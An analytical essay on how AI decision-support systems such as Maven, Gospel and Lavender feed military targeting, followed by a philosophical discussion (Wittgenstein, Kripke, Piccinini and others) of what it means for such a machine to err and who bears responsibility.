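# Responsibility and Trust When Machines Advise on Military Force

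## What military decision support systems do

A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, in supply and maintenance as well as in combat. Older systems follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. It is often hard to trace how an input to one of these systems led to its output.

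Some military decision support systems only filter and flag information. Others forecast events, such as where enemy troops will move, or recommend actions. In targeting, they may recommend a building or a person to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the standard term but are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, and in some reported cases the software seems to have reduced the human role instead.

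### From a sensor to a strike

Targeting is mostly office work. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the sequence at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The sequence begins when a commander asks for options for a given scenario.

Suppose one of those options is a warehouse that may hold missiles. A satellite photographs it, and a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise kinds of object in images) labels the trucks outside. Each label appears as a yellow box on the screen of the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An analyst then confirms or rejects each label.

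Next, the intelligence directorate adds the warehouse to a database of thousands of possible targets, which it builds from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. It also keeps a separate "no strike" list of places such as schools. From then on, most of the people who work on the target see only its database entry, so an outdated entry can do a lot of harm. The school in Minab, Iran, that US missiles destroyed on 28 February 2026 was still recorded as a military facility.

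*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target with a munition, and Maven offers options that the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of the strike would be. Software may also play a part at this stage. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir, which builds Maven, has given its system automated reasoning that evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. The report does not establish how much weight any lawyer gave the output.

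Planning staff turn the approved entries into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircrews and launch crews. After the strike, software helps assess the damage and can produce a new target list within minutes. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain. US policy requires people to select every target, which they formally do.

### Approving and deciding

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision support systems by the phases of targeting in which each is used. An autonomous weapon works only in the attack phase, while a decision support system can work in nearly every phase, from drawing up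 the target list to assessing the damage.

Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon produces a false positive, wrongly identifying a person or object as a target, it attacks unless something stops it. A false positive from a decision support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Safety measures for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limiting where, when and against what they can operate, while those for decision support depend on whether the user can challenge a bad recommendation.

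Whether a system only supports an operator's decision can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air defence system uses the same hardware in two modes. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected. The system can also run in "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a system is classified depends on configuration and orders as much as on the machine.

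In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze argues that having a human present does not guarantee that the human exercises judgement. Officials often speak as if a person's presence settled the matter. She quotes Frank Whitworth, who then headed the US agency running Maven, describing the system as a tool for decision-making and "not a decision-maker".

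The reasons for this are fairly mundane. Whoever approves a target chooses from the options the software displays, in the order it sets, and has no prompt to consider what it filtered out. The approver may have no source of information except the one that produced the recommendation, and may have no time. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how one US Army corps developed Maven, reports that army leaders hoped firing units would make a thousand targeting decisions in an hour, counting dismissals as well as choices. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If twenty people shared the work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. This was a goal, not a measured rate, but it suggests how little scrutiny human approval could involve.

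Approval can still be a real decision, as when an analyst goes back to the original imagery, finds a playground and removes the entry from the target list. But the signature looks the same whether or not anyone checked, so a record of how often reviewers refuse, and why, would be far more informative.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google was an early contractor and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over the work, and the product grew from a video tool into a single map-based display for intelligence, targeting and command. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives a figure of 179 for Central Command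 in 2024.

Probasco found that, in exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Much of the saving came from eliminating tedious work, such as carrying data by hand between systems that could not exchange it. CSIS infers that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the exercise result shows only that a small team kept pace with a large one. Exercises use practice targets, so they would not reveal a mistake such as targeting a school.

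Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That averages about 340 a day. At the same conference, another official, James Mazol, said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Stanley's figure does not separate targets that Maven suggested from those on lists that analysts had compiled years before. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on how well the system had performed in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

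The public evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model, is weaker. It is well established that Maven includes Claude, since Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model to classified networks, but what Claude did there is disputed. According to the Washington Post, Maven with Claude in it generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026), which summarises the Post's story, attributes that claim to two unnamed people. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) recounts that the Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among Claude's uses.

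Defense One argues that Claude recommends no targets itself and works more as an interface connecting the other models. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Post's sources were describing the combined system. If an officer reads only a language model's summary of what a dozen other programs have found, it hardly matters to the officer which component "recommended" the target, though it matters a good deal to anyone who later wants to find the fault.

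Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave them six months to remove it. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have lifted its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude in the meantime.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which deals with people. Most of what the public knows about both comes from investigations that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. His sources were unnamed current and former Israeli intelligence officers.

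Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures measure how many targets were nominated in a given time, not how many air strikes were carried out.

The second investigation, Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), described a system that marked Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. Abraham's sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, that its list at one point held as many as 37,000 names, and that about one in ten identifications was wrong. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but said it could not verify them. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the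 person was male (reprinted in Longreads 2024).

Human Rights Watch (2024) found a public presentation from February 2023 that suggests how software could produce such a score. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method starts with people the army already suspects. An algorithm looks for features that they share in surveillance data, then searches the rest of the population for people with the same features. A book by the unit's commander mentions features such as being in a chat group with a known suspect and frequently changing phone or address.

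The result is a score for how closely a person resembles known suspects. Turning these scores into a list of targets requires a threshold, which officers reportedly set. Lowering it adds people who resemble the suspects less. So a good part of the human decision happens before any individual name reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer may not know about it.

The army, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), rejects most of this. In April 2024 it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, The Guardian, 2024). In a longer explanation (2024, last updated October 2026), the IDF says that an analyst must examine any suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must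 approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who likewise place the tools at "a very preliminary" stage of targeting.

The army's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. It also fits poorly with an army statement of November 2023, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, that acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The denial that the machines select targets by themselves is consistent with the account of the anonymous officers, who also said that a person approved every name. Both accounts could be accurate, since the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did on shift. Human Rights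 Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, so nobody outside the army can yet say how often practice matched the rules.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This charge fails if analysts made the individual assessments that the rules require, but it is serious if they spent 20 seconds on each name.

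### Blame, trust and intention

When one of these systems flags the wrong building, different people may be responsible, accountable and liable for the error. Someone is responsible for an outcome when it is fair to blame or praise them for it, or to ask them to answer for it. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, so a commander who never faces an inquiry may be responsible without being accountable. A party is liable when the law imposes a penalty or a duty to pay on it, in some cases even if it did nothing blameworthy.

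Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, as a driver relies on the brakes. Trust adds the belief that the other party has taken on some obligation, which is why a friend who lets someone down betrays their trust in a way that failed brakes do not.

An intention is an agent's aim in acting, and at least two real ones are involved here, the designer's and the operator's. In 2017, Maven's designer intended it to pick out objects in drone footage. Operators experimented with it and came to use it for choosing targets, a drift that Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call "intention creep". They raise it as a legal problem, since a review that cleared the system for the first use does not cover the second. It is also a philosophical problem, because whether an output is correct can depend on whose intention is used to judge it. Suppose the software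 puts a yellow box around a milk lorry. The box is correct if the designer wanted it to label every truck, but it is a mistake for an operator who takes yellow boxes to mean missile launchers.

A vision model assigns labels to patches of an image, and a ranking program sorts entries by a number. People talk as though these systems had aims of their own, saying that a machine "was looking for launchers" or "thought the lorry was one", but nothing in how officials or critics describe their workings requires such aims. Anyone who claims that a machine intended something has to argue for it, because the machine's output alone doesn't establish an intention.

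*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the AI-supported systems in the war largely performed their tasks as programmed. Yet the recommended targets for the first day included a primary school. If the machine had no intent in recommending the school, in what sense was it wrong, and who is responsible?

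## The view that machines are right or wrong only by human purposes

One view is that a machine can be wrong only in the way a stopped clock is wrong. The clock breaks no law of physics, and its hands are in the wrong place only because people want to read the time from them. On this view, software that recommends a target can likewise be wrong only by falling short of what its designers or operators wanted.

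The main arguments for the view concern arithmetic, where it seems least plausible. Establishing whether a building is a missile store takes evidence and judgement, but 68 + 57 is 125 whatever anybody wants. If any machine could be right or wrong independently of human purposes, it should be a pocket calculator.

### Wittgenstein's accidental calculator

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagined one that had come into existence by accident. Someone accidentally presses its keys, or an animal walks over it, and it gives the product of 25 and 20.

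*Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) quotes Wittgenstein's reply, which is neither a yes nor a no: it is essential to mathematics that its signs "are also employed in mufti", meaning in civilian clothes. Numerals must also be used outside sums, for example to count sheep or settle bills. The accidental machine's "500" has no such use. Had the machine produced "501", it would have misled nobody, and it is hard to say what would have gone wrong. If a shop used the same machine to add up bills, "501" would overcharge a customer who owed 500.

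He had made a related distinction much earlier, in the *Tractatus*, where he wrote that calculation is not an experiment. Whatever comes out of an experiment is its result, but a calculation can come out wrong because people hold it to a rule they accepted beforehand.

In 1947 Wittgenstein wrote that the mathematician Alan Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". These machines, which Turing described in 1936, are abstract devices that read and write symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. They became the standard definition of what a computer can do.

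Scholars disagree over whether the remark attacks Turing. Shanker (1987), in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, set the two men against each other. His later book, *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (2002), opens with the claim that Wittgenstein disputed Turing's version of Church's thesis, which holds, roughly, that Turing's machines can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, thinks that Wittgenstein was giving Turing credit. Turing's model was a human clerk who follows rules step by step without thinking about them, so on Floyd's reading the remark describes how Turing's analysis works. Lupacchini agrees with Floyd and cites the logician Robin Gandy, who pointed out that Turing's analysis does not refer to calculating machines. Wittgenstein's biographer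 Ray Monk heard Floyd's case and remained unconvinced.

Floyd seems to be right about the 1936 paper, which starts from a person computing. But the view under discussion is compatible with either reading. If Wittgenstein was praising Turing, his point was that the rules in the machine were rules for people first.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this line of thought into an argument against functionalism, the theory that minds relate to brains roughly as software relates to hardware. He sketched the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), who worked from a transcript, says in *Kripke on Functionalism* that Kripke was speaking for himself in the lectures, so it matters little that Floyd denies Wittgenstein meant anything of the kind.

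Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, illustrates the argument with a machine that has only ever received numbers below 57. Given 2 and 2, it returned 4; given 20 and 30, it returned 50; and given 56 and 56, it returned 112. Then someone enters 68 and 57, and it returns 5.

The obvious verdict is that the adding machine has broken. But Kripke defined another function, which he called "quus":

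x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every earlier output fits quus exactly as well as it fits plus. And for 68 and 57, the correct answer under quus is 5. So there are two possible answers from the machine and two possible verdicts on each:

| Output for 68 and 57 | Judged as addition | Judged as quus |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Correct | Malfunction |
| 5 | Malfunction | Correct |

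A physicist could use a complete record of every voltage in the machine to determine which row applies, but not which column to use.

A few more tests would expose this trick, but the sceptic can always move the threshold. Burgess describes "nultiplication", which agrees with multiplication for all numbers below some N and otherwise gives zero. N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so no test that anybody will ever run will distinguish the two.

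Ordinary computers do something quite similar to the quus machine, as a computer scientist pointed out in the comments under Feser's essay. A 32-bit register holds whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that number returns the register to 0. The same circuit with the same voltages therefore produces a serious error in a bank's ledger but the right answer in a program that relies on numbers wrapping round, as many checksum routines do.

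For Burgess, the crucial point is that "malfunctioning" expresses a relation, though it looks like a word for a physical property, such as "hot" or "magnetic". A machine malfunctions *considered as an implementation of* some program, much as a train is late relative to a timetable. People rarely notice this because they usually know who made the machine and why. Kripke asked his audience to think instead of an object that just fell from the sky, which is more or less the same example as Wittgenstein's accidental calculator.

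### Dispositions, wiring and simplicity

A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, as a glass would break if someone dropped it. So perhaps the machine is an adder because it would give the sum of any two numbers, including pairs nobody has tried.

No physical machine has that disposition. Its memory is finite and its parts wear out, so for large enough numbers it would give a wrong answer or none. A machine with a worn gear is also disposed to answer 5. If a machine's dispositions determined which function it computes, each machine would be computing exactly what it produces, and no machine could make an error.

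Asking what the machine would do if it were working properly cannot settle whether it is an adder, because "properly" here means "as an adder". The philosopher Jeff Buechner's exposition of Kripke, *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), explains why this is circular. To know which function a machine computes, one has to idealise its behaviour by setting breakdowns aside, but one cannot tell what counts as a breakdown without already knowing the function.

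Several of Feser's readers, some of them programmers, objected that an engineer could open the machine and look. They are partly right. A machine built to compute quus would probably contain a part that compares each input with 57, whereas an adder with a jammed gear would not, and an engineer could tell the two apart. But finding a part does not show whether it is a defect. Another reader gave the example of a fuse, which does what its manufacturer made it to do when it melts, even though a circuit has failed when an ordinary wire melts.

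Even a single logic gate can be read as computing two different functions. Suppose a gate outputs a low voltage whenever at least one of its two inputs is low. It computes OR if low stands for 1, and AND if low stands for 0.

One proposal is that simplicity settles which function a machine computes, since addition is plainly simpler than quus. Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis make a stronger claim, that some functions mark real divisions in nature regardless of what people think. Burgess can reply only with disbelief. The view may have some appeal for addition, but it would help little with targeting, because treaties, rules of engagement and commanders' orders, not nature, determine what counts as a "lawful target".

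Someone who asks the designer can settle whether the machine is right or wrong, but also concedes that the answer depends on human purposes, since what the designer wanted is not a physical feature of the machine.

A harder objection is that the argument also applies to people. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the designer meant plus, and not quus, by "plus". If nothing does, human purposes are as indeterminate as gears and cannot provide a standard for calling a machine right or wrong. Feser thinks the case against machines does not depend on solving this puzzle about people. This seems fair, since anyone who holds an inquiry assumes that people can mean one thing and not another. But the view depends on that assumption, which remains undefended.

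### Buechner's robots

Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, applied Kripke's argument about minds to ordinary computers and concluded that it threatens the textbook definition of a computer as a physical machine for performing physical computations. *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* (Buechner, 2018), published in the journal *Information*, extends the argument to robots. It starts from the fact that any physical computer can break down. A robot that seems to be computing function F normally might instead be computing another function, G, while broken, and one that seems to be computing G while broken might be computing F normally. Observation cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to stipulate which function the robot computes, and there is no further fact that could make the stipulation right or wrong.

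This changes the question of what robots should do. Buechner asks whether robots should perform risky surgery on human beings, and also whether they should do so *given* certain stipulations about what actions they perform. A patient would presumably want it to be a fact that the robot is removing a tumour, rather than a convention adopted by the hospital.

Buechner considers the objection that a diagnostic tool would reveal the machine's true function. But such a tool compares the machine with a reference that a person has to choose. He also considers software that mathematicians have proved correct. Such a proof shows that a program matches a specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, but it cannot show that the specification was right. Turner (2020) explains in *Computational Intention* that the proof does not cover the hardware either, because only experiment can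 establish how a physical device behaves.

The strongest objection, which Buechner also discusses, is that it doesn't matter if a computer might break down. Surgeons and manufacturers agree on what a surgical robot is for, and a stipulation that nobody disputes serves almost as well as a fact. Problems arise when people disagree about what a system is for, or never decided. Buechner's article on ordinary computers leaves open which user makes the stipulation and what competence that user needs. This is a practical problem for a targeting system that several organisations build, buy and use.

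### Stabler's reply

In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) took Kripke to argue that computational theories cannot say without circularity that a physical system computes any particular function with infinitely many inputs, such as addition. He replied that the standard account of computing needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration" to avoid this circularity.

On the standard account, a physical system computes a function when its physical states can stand for the steps of a computation, so that each physical change corresponds to the next step. To avoid circularity, the account must describe normal conditions without mentioning the function. It could list only physical conditions: a temperature between 0 and 70 degrees, a steady voltage, and extra memory whenever the machine runs out. These conditions do not presuppose addition, and the machine is an adder if it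 would produce the sum of any two numbers under them.

This works rather well against quus. A working calculator under those conditions would return 125 for 68 and 57, so it is not a quus machine, regardless of what anyone stipulates. If Stabler aims to defend the claim that physical systems compute definite functions, that may be all he needs.

It does much less to explain error. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel had left a few entries out of a lookup table, so every chip with that design had the same gap. The affected chips were not overheated, underpowered or damaged. By the list of physical conditions above, the Pentium flawlessly computed a function slightly different from division. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst has defended a similar conclusion.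 Most people would say that the chip divided badly, which is a case of miscomputation, where a system computes but breaks the standard for that computation.

One could get that verdict by adding "the lookup table is complete" to the list of normal conditions, but only somebody who knew that Intel wanted the chip to divide would know to add it. So Stabler removed the circularity from the question of what a machine computes, but it returns when we ask whether the machine made an error.

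This leaves a view that is weaker than Buechner's but easier to defend. There may well be a fact about which function a machine computes, whatever people stipulate, but physics alone gives no reason to call one of its outputs a mistake. That reason has to come from a standard, though a rival theory holds that a machine's proper function, fixed by its history of selection or design, can provide one.

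The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that a machine's own aims could not provide the standard for judging it right or wrong, because forming an intention requires a first-person point of view, which no machine can have. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds, and probably his life. Berkich may be right that a machine could in principle have intentions, but that does not show that a program which sorts phone records has any.

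### What an inquiry would have to establish first

If a machine can be wrong only by the standard of human purposes, an inquiry into a wrongful strike has to establish what people wanted the machine to do before it examines the machine itself.

Turner shows why this matters with the example of the greatest common divisor, defined as the largest number that divides two others. For 12 and 18, it is 6. This definition isn't about any particular program until someone gives it authority over one, which makes it a specification. If the program then returns 3 for 12 and 18, the program is at fault and somebody should fix it. But a person who found the same program on a scrap of paper might use the definition as a *theory* of what the program does. A result of 3 would then show that the theory is false, and the person should change the theory, not the program.

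In a dispute about targeting, the same sentence can be a specification or a description. Suppose a system has marked a baker with no connection to any armed group. If the army had adopted the sentence "this system marks members of armed groups" as a specification, the system made an error. If the sentence was only an officer's impression of what the system did, the officer was wrong. A more accurate description would be that the system marks people whose data resemble those of known suspects, as the baker's may well have. The baker is in the same danger either way, but in the first case an inquiry should look at those who built and tested the system, and in the second at those who described it to its users and acted on the description.

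Turner adds that specifications usually begin as theories. Developers interview the client, guess what the client wants, and revise the guess until everyone agrees. The guess then becomes the rule by which they judge the product. Investigators of a strike would want to know when this happened and who agreed. They would also want documents from before the strike, such as contracts, test criteria and orders, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to remember the purpose that makes their own part look best. Buechner raises the problem of lying in connection with liability, and a standard that exists only by stipulation would be unusually easy to lie about.

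The designer's intention and the operator's may differ, as they did when Maven moved from labelling drone footage to choosing targets. The view doesn't settle whose intention should prevail. Former officials said of the AI in the Iran war that "the system performed as programmed". On this view, that defence is incomplete, because a system can do what its programmers specified and still fail to serve the commander's purpose.

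The person who sets the standard is not automatically to blame when the system falls short of it. A ministry may write a good specification that a supplier fails to meet, or an operator may use a sound system for something its specification never covered.

An inquiry might also find no standard at all, because a unit started using a tool that seemed helpful and nobody wrote down what would count as a wrong answer. On this view, the tool's output would then be neither right nor wrong. The people who acted on it would still have to explain why they used it to choose targets without first setting a standard.

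## The view that a machine's function sets the standard

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of computer mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently than its designers intended. An error of conclusion happens when the machine's output means something false. Turing's deliberately silly example was a machine that only types "0 = 1" over and over, though it might be in perfect working order.

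He added a more realistic example, a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. Such a machine will sometimes be wrong even if every part works. Software that scores people by their resemblance to known suspects works this way, so some of its false positives will be errors of conclusion with no fault in the hardware.

An error of conclusion depends on somebody giving the output a meaning, and so on human purposes. Errors of functioning look like a more promising basis for a standard that doesn't depend on what people had in mind, because a thing can fail at its function without having any aims, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood.

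### Hearts and brakes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. If the pumping weakens, doctors call it heart failure, but a heart that pumped silently would work just as well. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explained the difference by history. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with similar hearts, so pumping is part of the reason hearts exist today, and the noise is not. Pumping is therefore what the heart is for, its "proper function", which depends on its history and not on what it happens to do.

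A malformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping it. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) quotes Millikan's remark that members of a functional category "can always be defective". It also quotes the philosopher Karen Neander, who pointed out that a brake is a brake because of what somebody designed it to do, whatever its structure. If only things that slow a lorry counted as brakes, a worn-out brake would no longer be a brake, and the driver could not complain that it was a bad one.

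This view seems to solve the problem that defeated the appeal to dispositions. A calculator with a worn gear is disposed to answer 5 when someone enters 68 and 57, but manufacturers kept making calculators of that type because they add, so 5 is wrong. Wittgenstein's accidental calculator has no such history and therefore no function. On this view too, its "501" would not be an error.

Kripke's sceptic can still reply that every sum that helped sell the calculators may have involved numbers below 57, and that those sums fit quus as well as addition. One can answer that customers bought the machines *for adding*, but that answer relies on the customers' purposes.

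### Piccinini's five standards

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini did most to apply the idea of function to computers. On his account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a rule. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines an error as follows:

A mechanism m miscomputes if m is computing function f on input i, f(i) = o₁, m outputs o₂, and o₂ ≠ o₁.

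For the faulty calculator, f is addition, i is the pair 68 and 57, o₁ is 125 and o₂ is 5. Never finishing also counts as an outcome, so a program that hangs when it should have returned an answer has miscomputed.

In his 2015 book, *Physical Computation*, Piccinini described miscomputation in terms of steps as well as results. A system miscomputes if it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow" through to the correct output. Suppose a targeting program is supposed to check every building against the no-strike list, but skips the check and happens to return a real arms depot. The program miscomputed by the 2015 description but not by the 2007 definition. The 2015 description is more useful to an army because a program that skips the check could return a hospital next time.

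In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) lists five standards that Piccinini recognises in his book for deciding what a system is "supposed" to do. The table applies them to an imaginary system that labels missile launchers in satellite photographs.

| Standard | How the launcher detector could fail it |
|---|---|
| The designer's intentions | The designers wanted to find launchers, but the method they chose picks out any long vehicle, including milk lorries. |
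| The blueprint | The design is sound, but the factory fits a cheaper chip than the drawings require, and the system misses launchers in shadow. |
| What was built | A correctly made unit overheats, one memory cell changes state, and a launcher's coordinates move by a kilometre. |
| The program | A programmer swaps latitude and longitude in one line of code. |
| The use | An operator feeds in thermal images taken at night, although the system works only on daylight photographs. |

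The same output can be wrong by one standard and right by another. Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, counts the flawed Pentium chips as a clear case of miscomputation, though they worked as built. Likewise, when former officials say that the AI in the Iran war "performed as programmed", they rule out only a failure of the system to work as built.

Real cases can be hard to classify. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, so the program used a value that was too small by about one ten-millionth of a second. After the computer had run continuously for roughly 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud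 travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

Piccinini's 2007 paper lists accumulated rounding errors among the kinds of miscomputation. But no part of the Patriot had broken, and the rounding would hardly have mattered in the short runs its designers expected. One could call the failure a programming error, or say that the crew used the system in a way it wasn't made for. The choice depends on how long the battery was supposed to run, which depends more on people's expectations than on the computer.

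### Errors at different levels of design

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, sort errors by the level of a system's design at which they arise. They argue that "malfunction", as philosophers usually apply the word to artefacts, covers only one type of miscomputation. An error of functioning occurs when the physical machine fails to carry out a sound design, whereas an error of design arises at a higher level. Investigators should trace design errors through the levels to whoever produced the system.

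With Floridi, they later illustrated the levels with a short program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. The top level is the specification, which is to obtain the factorial of a whole number. The levels below it are a definition of the function, an algorithm, the code, and the physical machine. Each level can go wrong separately. The definition might wrongly admit fractions, or the machine might have too little memory. If the algorithm adds at each step instead of multiplying, the program returns 11 for 4.

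A programmer who coded that faulty algorithm correctly would have made no coding error, and a test that compared the code with the algorithm would find none. Similarly, a contractor could show that a targeting system's software does everything the technical design requires while nobody checks whether the design matches what the commander asked for.

### What a system computes and what it should compute

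Piccinini's definition is awkward because it requires the faulty calculator to be "computing" addition even when it returns something other than the sum. It is unclear in what sense the calculator is then adding.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, thinks that philosophers have explained what a faulty system should be doing but neglected what it actually does. He writes that "to miscompute is to compute," so a computer with a dead battery is not miscomputing. A launcher detector that returns "launcher" for every image is also broken rather than miscomputing, because its input makes no difference to its output.

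He separates what a system computes from what it should compute, two questions that Piccinini had treated as one. The system's internal organisation alone determines what it computes, but what it should compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as the designer's intentions, the system's evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when it computes one function and should have computed another.

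Tucker describes a circuit that should treat anything up to 3 volts as a 0 and anything above 5 volts as a 1, and should return 0 when both inputs are 1. The circuit is faulty and responds in the same way to everything up to 6 volts. When it receives two inputs of 6 volts, it returns 3 volts. Under the intended labels, this looks like 0 from two 1s, which is correct. According to Tucker, the circuit computed 0 from two 0s, so it miscomputed even though it gave the right answer.

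A good record of results doesn't prove that a system is working properly. A detector might find every launcher in its trials because all the launchers stood on sand, and then fail when the army uses it in a forest.

Tucker also allows that a device can miscompute by one person's standard but not by another's. If two officers disagree about whether one of Maven's outputs was an error, one may be applying the designers' standard and the other the operators' standard.

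### False data and faultless processing

A misrepresentation stands for a state of affairs and gets it wrong, such as a map that shows a bridge where there is none. Piccinini distinguishes this from miscomputation. A painting can misrepresent its sitter without computing anything, and a machine that sorts strings of letters can miscompute by putting them in the wrong order, even if the strings mean nothing.

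Whether a computer processes its data correctly is also separate from whether its output is true. Suppose a database describes a clinic as a barracks, and a program ranks it by correctly applying its rules for barracks. The program has made no error, but it has processed false data. Now suppose the database places a depot three kilometres north of its real position, and a sign error in the program moves it three kilometres south. The program gives the correct location only because its error cancels the one in the database.

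At Minab, the school's entry still wrongly described it as a military facility. Software that processed this entry exactly as designed would not have miscomputed, however terrible the result.

*The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022), however, defends a semantic view, on which a system computes partly because its states represent things. Dewhurst, who rejects this view, points out that its supporters could count some misrepresentations as miscomputations, especially those caused by a physical fault. That might be a reasonable usage, but an army would still need to know whether to correct its records or repair its software.

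### The dilemma of Fresco and Shagrir

*The Challenge of Miscomputation* (Fresco and Shagrir, July 2026) argues that any account that explains computing by a norm, or a standard for what the system should do, has trouble explaining miscomputation. This standard could be one of two things.

The norm might be to compute a specific function, such as addition. A calculator that returns 5 for 68 and 57 then breaks the norm. But if complying with that norm is what makes the calculator a computing system, it isn't computing, so it cannot be miscomputing. Alternatively, the norm might be to compute some function or other. Returning 5 then complies, because 5 is what the quus function gives for 68 and 57. The calculator then computes without error, as does every other machine that computes.

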